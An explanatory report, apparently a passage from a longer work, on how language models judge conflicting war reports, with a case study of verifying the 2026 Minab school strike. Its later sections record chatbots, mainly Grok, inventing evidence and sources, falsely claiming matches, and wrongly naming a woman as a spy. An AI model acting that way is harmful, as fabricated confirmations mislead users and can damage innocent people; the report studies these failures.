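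Metales and colleagues got better results by removing copied reports from the model's input. In a simulated news stream, the share of copied lies that four models accepted fell by 10 to 24 percentage points when the models were shown only one report from each detected group of copies. The share of true claims they accepted fell by at most 4.2 points.

This method depends on finding the copies. A program that compared wording caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the articles that language models had rewritten. A second program looked for names, figures and quotations that were missing from the earlier article. It caught about nine in ten of phi4's rewrites, but only 17% of the cases where journalists had worked from the same source, because journalists usually add their own details. An article that combines the ministry's statement with a retired general's opinion would probably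 pass as a separate report.

### What a name changes

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) studied how models respond to the names of real news outlets. For each of 3,855 events, a model chose one of three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names and left the articles unchanged, many models, especially larger ones, chose according to the names. They often chose articles from right-leaning outlets once those articles carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist one.

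Telling the models not to be biased had little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference. Unlike the rule for weighing evidence that worked for Zhang and colleagues, this instruction gave the models no alternative to relying on the name.

The form of a source's name also affects how models weigh it. GPT-4.1-Nano favoured Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons under its full name, but in only 53% under its X handle. Models could similarly give less weight to a local reporter known mainly by a handle. They can also give more weight to information attributed to a false source. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed origin changes how much weight a model gives to information even when nothing in the text authenticates it.

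Models that run their own searches and reason between steps also prefer some sources to others. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 such models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.7-Flash, on requests for products, hotels and academic papers. It examined cases where a model chose only one of two results, and one result met one more of the user's requirements than the other. Models chose the worse result 68% of the time when it came from a favoured site and the better one came from a disfavoured site, compared with 2% of the time when the sites were reversed.

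None of these searches concerned news, so the percentages may not apply to it. But Song and colleagues also found that models relied on a site's name partly to fill in missing information, and that supplying the information weakened the preference. If this holds for war reporting, giving the model details of where a witness stood and what she could see would make it rely less on the name of the outlet that quoted her.

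In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements on 24 topics, including the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, while varying the supposed author's nationality. Without an author label, the models' average agreement was above 90%. When the label said "a person from China", agreement with statements about international relations fell by 24 points for DeepSeek Reasoner, 14 for Grok 2, and less than three for OpenAI's o3-mini.

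DeepSeek gave one statement arguing for Taiwan's independence 85% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from China", because it reasoned that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. In testimony, a statement against the speaker's own side usually deserves more weight. The statements in this experiment were opinions, so it does not measure how well models judge facts. But it shows that reasoning before answering does not by itself stop a model from judging a text by its author's nationality, since DeepSeek used its reasoning to justify rejecting the text.

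### Finding the witness in the article

A model has to notice that an article contains a witness before it can give that witness proper weight. *LLM Performance Benchmark for Journalistic Source Annotations* (Vincent, Shi and Fang, 2026) tested this on 43 stories, mostly from American local and national outlets. Trained students had marked 645 sourced statements, along with each source's name, type and title. They had also marked the words explaining why the reporter quoted that source, such as that the person had witnessed the event.

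Only two of the 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 80% accuracy at finding the sourced statements. All 13 did well on sources' names, types and titles, but none scored above 56% on the reason for quoting the source. Models can easily extract the title that gives a spokesman his authority, but a resident's authority usually comes from a phrase such as "who watched from her kitchen", which may be several paragraphs away from her quotation. The models were current in December 2025, and newer ones may do better.

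A model may also misclassify the event a report describes. Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, had models sort 1,000 events from Nigeria and 1,000 from Cameroon into categories such as battles and violence against civilians. They compared the results with the classifications of ACLED, a project that records conflict events. In Nigeria, Mistral 7B recognised attacks on civilians 22.5 percentage points less often when state forces had carried them out than when other armed groups had. The gap for OLMo 2 7B was 12.5 points. Neither model showed this pattern in Cameroon.

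Muki and Owolabi also trained two models on ACLED's African data, which classified about 97% of the Nigerian events correctly. They report that the models were still biased towards state actors, and were 36.5% more likely to label state violence in Nigeria as legitimate in otherwise identical situations. The evidence for this bias is mixed. One of the models, AfroConfliBERT, labelled state forces' actions as violence against civilians much less often than other groups' actions, but its error rates for the two did not differ significantly. Part of the difference in labelling may therefore reflect differences in what state forces and other groups did.

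Other errors were unfavorable to the armed forces on both sides. Gemma 3 4B classified 18% of battles as attacks on civilians and never classified an attack on civilians as a battle. Adding condemnatory phrases to a description changed up to 34% of the general-purpose models' classifications in Nigeria and up to 67% in Cameroon. All of these models are small, so the study is a better guide to cheap automated monitoring than to leading chatbots.

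### Declining to choose

When two tables give different birth dates and neither has a source, the right answer is that nobody can tell which is correct. Schuster and colleagues repeated their experiment with "Can't be answered" as a third option. Seven of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 4%, whether or not the tables had sources. The highest average was 59%, for Qwen2.5 32B without sources, and it fell to 46% when the sources were named. *Abstention*, or declining to choose between conflicting claims, was more common in some of the larger models, but the largest OLMo model almost never abstained.

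Metales and colleagues found that models abstained more often when given an "Unsure" option. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasonably answered "Unsure" 89% of the time when given one report about an unknown person. That fell to 41% with three identical copies and to zero with three reworded reports. Repetition therefore affects whether a model abstains as well as which claim it accepts. A system may be suitably cautious about a resident's single interview but not about the ministry's statement, because so many sites have rewritten it.

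A model can also follow one source without telling the user that another contradicts it. Assefa and Cho (2026), in *Hidden Commitment*, gave Qwen 0.8B, a very small model, pairs of contradictory documents and told it to describe any disagreement before answering. It mentioned the conflict in only 35% of its answers. In one case, one document dated the first Pokémon game to 1996 and the other to 1989, and the model replied only that the game came out in 1989.

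The researchers could tell almost without error from the model's internal activity which document it was drawing on. When they altered a different part of that activity, the model's answers mentioned the conflict in 46 of 109 cases where they had previously omitted it. Developers could monitor this activity to flag answers that give one side of a dispute without disclosing it, though larger models may need different methods.

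## Checking testimony against pictures, satellite images and records

A language model that finds only the ministry's announcement and the resident's denial has to weigh one party's word against the other's. Investigators can often check the claim against other evidence, because someone filmed the event, a satellite photographed the site afterwards or an office kept a list. *Open-source verification* means checking a claim against public material of this kind.

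The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), written by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center, is the standard guide for people who investigate war crimes online. It divides verification into three parts. In *source analysis*, investigators find out who made a picture or statement, where that person was and what they stood to gain. In *technical analysis*, they examine the file for signs of editing. In *content analysis*, they compare what the file shows with facts they can check separately, such as the position of a building or the weather that day.

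The investigation of the strike on a primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, used pictures, satellite images and records. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh school and hit a neighbouring compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Foreign investigators could not visit. According to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), Iran shut down the internet that day and kept most foreign journalists out, and the victims' families feared punishment for speaking. Much of the footage therefore came through Iranian officials and state media, who had an interest in what it showed.

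### Finding and saving the original

Within hours, a video of a crowd outside a smoking, half-collapsed building was circulating on Telegram. In New Lines Magazine's *Investigation Debunks Claims IRGC Bombed Iranian School* (2026), an investigative journalist describes how they checked the video. The journalist took screenshots from several points in it and used reverse image searches on Google, Bing and Yandex to look for other copies of the images. None was older than 28 February.

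An older copy would have proved that the video showed something else. Finding none is weaker evidence, because search engines cover only part of the internet. The Berkeley Protocol recommends speaking of the "first copy found online" rather than the first copy online, since people may have shared the file privately or deleted an earlier upload.

When investigators can identify the person who uploaded a video, they read that person's other posts. Someone who claims to be filming in Minab but has spent the week posting from another country probably got the video from somebody else. The file may also contain *metadata*, such as the time of recording and the phone's coordinates. Social media platforms often remove it, so its absence means little.

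Investigators save a copy early because platforms often remove graphic footage, which can be the best evidence of a crime. For use in court, the protocol's minimum is the web address, the page's underlying code and a capture of the full page. It also recommends recording a *hash*, a short string of characters that a program calculates from the file. Changing a single pixel produces a different hash, so a matching hash shows that nobody has altered the file since the investigator saved it, but not that the file was genuine to begin with. A link in a chatbot's answer offers no such protection, since the page can change or disappear.

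### Finding the place

*Geolocation* means working out where a picture was taken by matching what it shows to maps and satellite images. A source had told New Lines Magazine's journalist that the school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base on Resalat Boulevard. The journalist searched along that road in Google Earth and OpenStreetMap for about half an hour before finding large trees and a building outline that matched the video. Meanwhile, someone on Telegram had matched the pattern of the kerb.

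The source's tip saved time and also made the geolocation more reliable, just as the geolocation made the testimony more reliable. Suppose, with invented figures, that one building in 100,000 would match the video by chance. An investigator who searched 100,000 buildings across Iran should expect one false match. Along a boulevard with 200 buildings, the chance of a false match is about 0.2%.

The journalist and two other researchers arrived at the same coordinates, which New Lines Magazine counts as three independent results. The results may not have been entirely independent, because the journalist saw the match on Telegram before finishing. This matters less than it would with witnesses, because anyone can open the satellite image and repeat the comparison. European broadcasters also worked together to locate the school, using Farsi signs on nearby Guard buildings, according to *AI on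 the frontlines*, a report from the European Broadcasting Union's verification network.

Investigators used the same method on a widely shared photograph of graves being dug for the victims. After false fact-checks cast doubt on the picture, the Indian fact-checking site Alt News matched the burial site to Minab's cemetery on Google Maps. It also found that Reuters had published the photograph on 2 March, crediting Iranian sources. The match shows where the graves were, but counting them would not give the death toll. A resident told the Associated Press that parents could take their children's bodies home to their villages, although many chose to bury them together.

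Other pictures of the aftermath were fakes. One showed people leaning over rows of body bags. Siwei Lyu, a specialist in digital forensics, told the British fact-checkers Full Fact that several shrouds carried identical portraits, while other faces were featureless smears. The account that posted the earliest copy Full Fact found said it had shared the AI-generated image "symbolically". Iran's embassy in Austria posted a picture of a blood-spattered schoolbag. Spanish fact-checkers used Google's detection tool to trace it to the company's AI. Children really had died, so a system that treated the fakes as evidence against reports of the strike would have rejected a true account.

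### Telling the time from shadows

Once investigators know where a camera stood and which way it pointed, they can often estimate the time from shadows. A shadow points directly away from the sun, and software can calculate the sun's position for any place, date and time. In Minab on 28 February, the calculation gives roughly these directions:

| Local time | Direction of shadows |
|---|---|
| 10:30 | 33° west of north |
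| 11:30 | 10° west of north |
| 13:30 | 37° east of north |
| 14:30 | 53° east of north |

A ten-degree error in measuring a late-morning shadow would shift the estimated time by about 25 minutes, which is too little to mistake a morning video for an afternoon one.

*Two Waves of Bombing*, by Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public online material, applied this method to several videos. In one, filmed from about 2.5 kilometres away, at least ten missiles land in 50 seconds. The shadows indicate that it was filmed between 10:30 and 11:30. In another, a missile hits the Guard compound between 13:30 and 14:30. A Telegram video from around the time of the morning attack shows the school already in ruins. Bellingcat therefore concluded that there were at least two waves of strikes, and that the school was in ruins before the later one.

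Shadows can't establish the date, because they look almost the same the day before, or on the same day a year earlier. Weather sometimes helps, but it is better at ruling dates out than confirming them. The Associated Press describes clear skies over Minab that morning, which would contradict a video of rain but would fit videos from many other days.

Witnesses gave more exact times. Airwars (2026), a London group that records civilian deaths in war, quotes Fooziyeh Zakeri, a teacher injured in the strike, as saying that the first missile hit at about 11:16. An Iranian news site put it at 11:20, and social media posts began shortly after 11:30. The shadows make it unlikely that Zakeri was mistaken by an hour, but they could not have narrowed the time to a few minutes on their own.

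### Identifying the missile

On 8 March an Iranian news agency circulated a three-second video of a missile hitting a building. The Times of Israel's *New clip further implicates US in deadly strike on Iran girls' school* reports that Trevor Ball, a Bellingcat researcher, identified the missile as a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile. The United States was the only party to the war that had Tomahawks. NPR (2026) confirmed that the video was filmed from a building site across the street from the compound, and that details such as the sign on a clinic matched. An analyst told NPR that the missile did not look like any known Iranian cruise missile.

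But this missile came in the afternoon wave and struck a building in the Guard compound, not the school. The morning video is more relevant, and its fourth explosion is in the area around the school. It was filmed from too far away, though, for Bellingcat to tell whether the missile hit the school or another building about 100 metres away. Neither video shows an identifiable missile striking the school.

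Iran's foreign ministry released the morning video, along with a longer one of the afternoon wave. Someone had added labels and pauses to the afternoon video, and a few frames were out of order. Those edits are a reason for caution, but one of the impacts it shows also appears from a different angle in the three-second video, and satellite images show damage to the same buildings. The ministry did not reply when Bellingcat asked whether it had a longer recording. A government can mislead people without faking anything by choosing which clips to release, much as it can by choosing which witnesses to put forward.

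Iranian media also published photographs of missile fragments, which they said came from the school. Bellingcat recognised Tomahawk parts, and the New York Times matched a number on one fragment to a contract for the missile. Bellingcat could not confirm where the fragments were found. Tomahawks also hit the compound next door, so genuine fragments might have come from there.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that satellite images showed damage to the school and to at least five buildings in the compound. Older images showed that the school had been part of the compound until about ten years before the attack, when a wall went up between them. That history suggested a possible reason for the strike, and later reporting supported it.

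A satellite image taken after an attack shows the damage, but rarely who attacked or exactly when. People also fake such images, as DW's *Fake satellite images distort Iran conflict* (2026) describes. Investigators are safest getting them directly from the satellite's operator, although some operators restricted images of the region during the Iran conflict.

### Testing the rival accounts

Within a day, supporters of Iran's former monarchy were saying that a Revolutionary Guard rocket had misfired and landed on the school. They posted a picture of the supposed launch that showed snow-capped mountains, which can't be seen from Minab. The picture was from Zanjan, about 800 miles away. Similar accounts then shared a screenshot in which the Guard appeared to confess, but another researcher found that it came from a pro-monarchy Telegram channel. Some people argued that children would not have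 been in class on a Saturday, although Saturday is a school day in Iran. Grok also told users for hours that a genuine picture of the destruction was old.

Debunking the picture and the screenshot removed the evidence for a misfire but did not disprove it, since a rocket can fail without being photographed. The morning video is stronger evidence against a misfire because it shows ten explosions in and around a military base in 50 seconds, which one failed rocket would not cause.

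Footage also helped to sort out conflicting accounts of the strike itself. Zakeri said two missiles hit the school less than a minute apart, and Zahra, an 11-year-old pupil, described two a few seconds apart. But a Red Crescent doctor said that after the first explosion the principal moved children to the prayer room and phoned their parents, and that a second bomb then hit the room. Moving the children and making the calls would probably have taken longer than a minute.

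The morning video shows missiles landing seconds apart, which fits Zakeri's and Zahra's accounts better than the doctor's. The Associated Press and Airwars also found that staff had begun phoning parents before any missile hit, after hearing that bombs were falling on Tehran. The doctor may have merged these earlier calls with the strike, or heard the story from someone else. But the doctor could still be right if a missile hit the school before the recording started. Iranian officials said three missiles had struck the school, but in July the Associated Press still considered the number unknown.

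### Counting the dead

The number of deaths changed for months:

| Date in 2026 | Source | Reported deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February, within hours | Iranian state broadcaster | 40 |
| 28 February | Governor of Minab | 51 students |
| 28 February, later | Red Crescent | At least 108 |
| 1 March | Education ministry | 149 students |
| Early March | Iranian state media | 168 |
| 9 April | Prosecutor in Minab | 156 |
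| 8 October | Airwars | At least 157 |

Much of the early increase is to be expected while rescuers are still digging. The later fall is more surprising, because by April the figure of 168 had become a national symbol. Iran's negotiators named their team "Minab 168", and its footballers later arrived at the World Cup wearing pins with the number. The prosecutor's lower figure was awkward for the government, which makes it more believable than the one it replaced. Officials could not identify about 40% of the bodies at first, so they may have counted some victims twice before DNA tests identified the remains.

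Airwars does not accept an official list without outside confirmation. It searched for each of the prosecutor's 156 names in independent sources, such as interviews with relatives, and at first matched 152. It has since named 157 people, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, but its web page still has an older paragraph that gives the total as 152. If a retrieval system passed only that paragraph to a model, the model would give an outdated answer based on a reputable source.

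Naming victims can also correct mistakes unrelated to the total. Boys had classes on the ground floor of this school and girls on the floor above, and the prosecutor counted 73 boys among the 120 students killed. Many headlines, including Bellingcat's, called it a girls' school.

### Responsibility and intent

The best evidence on who hit the school came from American officials. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had blamed the strike on a US targeting mistake. Officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had set the coordinates using outdated data from when the building belonged to the base. An official later told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school up to seven years earlier, but that the people who developed targets did not know.

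These officials spoke anonymously and had some interest in describing the strike as an honest mistake. But admitting that an American missile killed more than a hundred children was against their side's interest. Their account also fits the old satellite images and the missile fragments, which came from other sources.

President Trump publicly said the opposite. In March he blamed Iran, saying its weapons were inaccurate. Ramirez Uribe and Tuquero (2026), writing for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, noted that he had contradicted the visual evidence while the military was still investigating. In June he said that "missiles [were] flying all over the place" and that he did not think it was the United States.

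The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that an independent investigation began in March and that investigators interviewed service members involved. In September, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released the findings. According to Newsweek, the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials described the unpublished review and attributed the strike to old satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI, among other failures.

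An AI system can therefore say that the evidence strongly supports American responsibility, and that the US government has not formally accepted it. It has much less evidence about intent. One account that Airwars collected says the second missile "targeted" children who had survived the first. A video can show that two missiles landed close together, but not what the people who launched them believed was in the building. Establishing that would take targeting records and interviews with the officers, both of which the Pentagon controls.

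Even if the officers did not know about the school, they may have been careless. The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to check that a target is military, and the school's brightly coloured walls had been visible on Google Earth for eight years. In November, the legal scholars Amann and Dannenbaum were still examining whether the strike broke international humanitarian law (*The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, 2026).

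### Events that nobody films

Iran's government wanted the world to see what had happened in Minab. But when the authorities who control a place are the suspects, they have reason to stop people filming, and witnesses may provide nearly all the evidence.

This happened during the 2020–2022 war in Tigray, in northern Ethiopia, where the government cut off communications and kept most journalists out. In November 2020, Eritrean soldiers fighting on Ethiopia's side killed hundreds of civilians in the town of Axum. Amnesty International's report *The Massacre in Axum* (2021) relied mainly on 41 survivors and witnesses, some of whom had fled to Sudan. Satellite images showed signs of new burials near two churches, which supported their accounts.

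Witnesses identified the killers as Eritrean soldiers by their accents and the number plates on their vehicles. The images could not show whose soldiers they were. At the time, Ethiopia and Eritrea both denied that Eritrean troops were in Tigray. Ethiopia's prime minister admitted their presence in March 2021, four months after the massacre. An AI system that trusted only claims supported by images might have accepted that there were graves in Axum but rejected the witnesses' correct account of who did the killing.

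Missing footage, like the missing coverage of Volnoye, counts against a report only if someone would probably have filmed the event and been able to publish the video. That is likely in a city with working phones, but during a communications blackout the absence of video is almost no evidence against the report.

Online material can be unrepresentative even when there is plenty of it. The Berkeley Protocol gives the example of an investigator searching for evidence of rape. Most of what people publish concerns women of reproductive age and attacks outside marriage, so the search will tend to miss men, boys, older women and women raped by their husbands. The protocol advises investigators to widen their searches and consult people who know the coded language that survivors use. An AI system that ranks wars or crimes by the amount of visual evidence would need the same correction.

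### How well AI can locate a picture

AI models can do part of this work. Bellingcat's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* describes a summer 2025 trial that used 20 of the group's own holiday photographs, ranging from city streets to remote countryside. Bellingcat scored each answer from 0 to 10, with 10 for an exact location such as a neighbourhood or hiking trail.

Google's AI Mode did best overall of the 24 models in Bellingcat's test. It was the only one to recognise a beach in the Dutch town of Noordwijk, where a Ferris wheel stands behind the dunes. Most older models chose Scheveningen, another Dutch resort with a Ferris wheel, but overlooked that the wheel there is on a pier. The strongest versions of GPT-5 chose France. GPT-5 generally did worse than o4-mini-high, the older OpenAI model that had done best in Bellingcat's previous test two months earlier. Most of the models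 made something up at least once.

GeoRC, a benchmark from January 2026, also examined the reasons models gave. The best model located 90% of the images, compared with 96% for human experts, but its reasons were weaker than theirs. Both tests are old for this field, and current models may do considerably better.

A model needs to give sound reasons for a geolocation so that other people can repeat it. If it names the right street but cites a sign that isn't in the picture, its answer is only a lead that still has to be verified. Leads can still save investigators a lot of time, because someone can compare a suggested location with satellite images in minutes, whereas finding the school in Minab took half an hour even with the name of the road. The same guess is more dangerous when a chatbot gives it to a user who will not check it.

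Holiday photographs are also an imperfect substitute for war footage, where smoke and rubble can hide the features a model relies on. Well-known war pictures have a different problem, because a model may have learned their captions in training. Bellingcat dropped five photographs from its second test because it had already published them. If thousands of posts name the wrong city for a photograph of Minab, a model could repeat that city without comparing the picture with a map.

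## What chatbots told users during recent wars

In a war, people ask chatbots about pictures whose origin they don't know, often within minutes of seeing them, whereas Bellingcat knew where its holiday photographs came from. Most of the documented errors come from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, because users of the social network X can tag it under any post and it replies in public. Indicator, a publication about online deception, reports that "@grok is this true?" was the most common message to the chatbot in its first six months on X. Researchers can collect thousands of these replies, while ChatGPT and Claude mostly answer in private. Grok's larger number of documented errors therefore doesn't show that it is worse than its rivals.

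A chatbot can match a picture to the wrong event, treat a fake as real, treat real material as suspect, or cite a source or detail that doesn't exist. One answer often contains several of these errors.

### A fake video of an airport

In June 2025, after Iran fired missiles at Israel, an AI-generated video of a ruined airport drew more than 6.8 million views on X. The user who posted it said it was real and challenged others to check with Grok. When that user tagged Grok, it called the video "likely fabricated", but other users kept asking Grok about it.

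DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* reviewed about 130,000 Grok posts on the conflict, including replies about a video said to show damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Users tagged Grok 353 times about the video, and it answered 312 times. Before X attached a correction to the post, 31% of the answers accepted this claim, and another 3% accepted that the damage was real but placed it at a different airport. Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the destruction within the same minute.

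In some answers, Grok treated the fake video as real because it wrongly matched the damage to a real missile attack on the airport by Yemen's Houthi movement on 4 May. In others, it invented evidence, claiming that text in the video read "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport" when the only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

For another fake video, which showed buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, Grok cited accurate reports from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. Those reports were good evidence that Iran had struck Israel but almost no evidence that this video showed it, because real strikes prompt people to make fake videos as well as film real ones.

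When a chatbot answers inconsistently, users can repeat a question until they get the answer they want. If each answer has a 31% chance of accepting the video and the answers are independent, someone who asks three times has a 67% chance of at least one acceptance. They can then post a screenshot of only that answer, much as an army can telephone 20 residents and broadcast only the one whose account suits it.

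Grok's answers improved once the post had a Community Note, a correction that X's users write and rate. The earliest screenshot showing the note is from 2:39 p.m., and Grok began citing the note a minute later. It did so 67 times, although some answers still called the video real.

Grok handled one rumour well. A post with over four million views said that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel. The same user had earlier posted this as an April Fools' joke. In the more than 170 answers that DFRLab checked, Grok consistently told users it couldn't verify the claim.

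### One school video in three countries

Grok made the opposite mistake with the video of the bombed school in Minab, which was real. *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?* (Chandra, 2026), an article for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, collected Grok's answers from the first day or so after the strike.

Grok told some users that the video showed the aftermath of the Taliban's attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan, in December 2014. Asked for proof, it linked to an NBC News report whose footage looked nothing like the video. When a user pointed this out, Grok invented a comparison, replying that the crowds, smoke, debris and a silver car "all match exactly". It also denied that the attack in the video had happened, saying there had been no American or Israeli strike on an Iranian school.

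The chatbot told other users that the video came from Kabul, where an attack on a school in May 2021 had killed dozens of girls. Later it correctly said that the footage was new and came from Minab.

Grok's right answer sounded no more certain than its wrong ones, so users could not have told from its confidence which to believe. It said that the picture of Minab "matches 100%" with that day's event, much as it had said that everything matched Peshawar. When users accused it of lying, Grok said that similarities with the Kabul footage had caused "initial confusion". That may be true, but this explanation is also generated text, and nobody outside xAI can check it against what the model did.

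### From a distrusted source to a fake picture

To support the Kabul answer, Grok said that news of the strike "comes only from Iranian state media (with no independent verification possible)". This is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that the video was old.

A report from an untrustworthy source is at worst no evidence either way. Iranian state media's report of a strike on a school could count against the strike only if they were more likely to announce a strike when there had been none than when there had been one. Suppose, with invented figures, that they would announce a real strike with probability 0.95 and a fictitious one with probability 0.20. Their report would then be 4.75 times as likely if the strike had happened as if it hadn't, so it would be evidence for the strike even though they often lie.

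The lack of independent confirmation is only weak evidence against the strike, because Iran's internet shutdown would probably have delayed confirmation of a real strike. If the chance of no confirmation was 0.9 with a strike and 1 without one, the combined ratio is about 4.3, which raises the probability of a strike from 50% to 81%.

Even someone who ignored all Iranian media would have had no reason to think the video came from Kabul. Whether missiles hit a school is a separate question from when someone filmed a video. Governments do put false captions on old footage, which is a good reason to search for an earlier copy, but distrust can't replace that search. Investigators matched the building to Minab on the day of the strike, using evidence that didn't depend on trusting Iran's government.

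Grok also discounted sources inconsistently. When it answered correctly, it cited the Spanish news agency EFE and IRIB, Iran's state broadcaster. EFE may have been relaying Iranian reports too, so Grok may have reached opposite conclusions from the same original source.

### Matches with better-known events

Chatbots also wrongly denied that a photograph showed graves being dug for the Minab victims. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1493* records that Gemini and Grok said it showed an unrelated disaster in Turkey or Indonesia. The entry is based on a single Guardian article. ASL19's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it for Iran War Content*, a review by the organisation behind the Persian fact-checking site Factnameh, also found that Grok told some users the graves were in Jakarta and gave others a different explanation.

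In August 2025, the news agency AFP reported a similar error involving its own photograph of a severely malnourished nine-year-old girl in Gaza City. Grok told users the photograph showed a girl in Yemen in 2018. It corrected the answer when users challenged it, then gave the Yemen answer again the next day. Correcting a chatbot in one conversation doesn't change the underlying model, so the next person to ask may get the same wrong answer.

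Peshawar, Kabul and Yemen's famine had all received years of coverage, while the events in the pictures were new. Steinert and Kazenwadel similarly found that GPT-3.5 gave small airstrikes the death tolls of better-known attacks. A model that recognises a general type of scene, such as a ruined school or a starving child, may name the example that appears most often in its training text. This explanation is an inference, but if it is right, pictures of recent victims are the most likely to be misidentified as showing someone else.

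A wrong match can also harm a living person. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, a user asked Grok to identify a woman photographed with Indian film celebrities. Chandra reports that Grok wrongly identified her as a YouTuber whom India had arrested on suspicion of spying for Pakistan.

In the same conflict, a video appeared to show the Pakistani military's chief spokesman admitting the loss of two fighter jets. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at UC Berkeley, told BOOM that it was a deepfake, but Grok said there was "no evidence suggesting it is AI-generated". A statement against interest is strong evidence, so a faked one is useful to the other side. An AI system therefore needs to establish that the spokesman made the statement before giving it extra weight.

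The table shows more wartime errors from ASL19's review and from tests of Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models by Full Fact.

| What the material was | What the chatbot said | Error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated video of missiles raining on Tel Aviv | Grok in English: real Iranian strikes, with a date. Grok in Arabic: linked to Gaza | False trust and wrong match | ASL19 |
| AI-generated picture of a missile dedicated to "Epstein Island victims" | Grok: the writing says "Death to Israel" | Invented detail | ASL19 |
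| Footage of an earlier Israeli strike in Gaza | Grok: recent footage from Tehran | Wrong match | ASL19 |
| Fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant | Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash: real | False trust | Full Fact |
| Scene from an Egyptian television series | ChatGPT: real footage of an Israeli soldier | False trust | Full Fact |
| Real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates | Gemini 3.1 Pro: AI-generated | False distrust | Full Fact |
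| Fire near Glasgow's main railway station | Grok: an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT: a 2024 fire in Tel Aviv | Wrong match | Full Fact |

In its answer about Glasgow, ChatGPT said that the video matched footage the Israeli outlet N12 had first posted on 26 October 2024, and it named a street in Tel Aviv. A Gemini model also dated the video to October 2024. ChatGPT's source looks invented, but two models are unlikely to invent the same month separately, so both may have found the same mistaken post or page. Anyone who took their agreement as confirmation of the date would have been wrong.

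The wording of a question can contribute to these errors. Alex Mahadevan, who runs a media literacy programme at the Poynter Institute, told ASL19 that Grok guesses what an image shows partly from the words of the question. This would explain why the missile video got different answers in English and Arabic. Alt News' *You know nothing Grok* notes that Grok also tends to copy the user's tone and language. When Alt News asked whether it was a dependable source for fact-checks, Grok said it was not fully dependable on its own.

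### Before and after a fact-check

Full Fact's tests show how much chatbots depend on other people's fact-checking. From February 2026, its reporters asked chatbots a neutral question about each claim just before publishing an article on it, and again afterwards. They found 39 major errors in the first five months.

Full Fact lists 39 cases, many of which include answers from more than one model. It recorded 33 before publication and six after. At least seven of the first 33 were about wars, and most of the others were about British politics and news.

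After Full Fact published its article, some models cited it and corrected themselves. Grok, for example, stopped calling a fake picture of burning ambulances real. But it still accepted the human chain around the power plant as real, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still said the real market fire was AI-generated. A published correction helps only if the system finds it, connects it with the picture and gives it more weight than the original claim.

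OpenAI and Google objected to the method. Full Fact used the developers' interface instead of the ordinary apps, and OpenAI said it mattered that the questions contained links to social media posts rather than the pictures. A model that couldn't open the link would have had to guess from the question. Google said the Gemini models tested were out of date and that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. However, Google ran its retest after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors and published its articles, so the retest can't show what the website would have told users earlier.

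ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI*, published in September 2026, gives a more favourable picture of Grok. The chatbot mentioned Factnameh three times on 27 February, 147 times on the 28th, when the war began, and 214 times on 1 March. By the ceasefire on 8 April, it had done so 560 times, in 17 languages. In many of these replies, Grok correctly said that footage came from Minab, sometimes within hours of the strike. It gave these correct answers, with a professional source, while telling other users that the school was in Peshawar.

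ASL19 has an interest in showing that chatbots use Factnameh's work. It also counted only the replies that mentioned Factnameh, which are the most likely to be right. Those replies are still good evidence that a quick fact-check can reach users through a chatbot. Fact-checkers prevent this when they block AI crawlers, sometimes without realising it. ASL19 cites a survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organisations blocked AI crawlers and 22.6% didn't know whether they did.

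Chatbots may also reduce the supply of corrections they rely on. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who estimated what would have happened to Community Notes if X had never introduced Grok. In the three months after the launch, the numbers of contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes all fell below that estimate. If people ask Grok instead of writing notes, Grok will have fewer notes to cite in later fact-checks. The evidence that Grok caused the shortfall is limited, because Zhou and Hou had to extrapolate from only three earlier months. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found little overlap between the posts that attracted Grok requests and those that attracted notes. Using Grok on a post also didn't predict whether users would go on to correct it.

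### The Chinese ship

A chatbot's error can do more damage when the reader doesn't know a chatbot was involved. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence report said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and US forces prepared to intercept it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN on 18 September and based on four anonymous sources.

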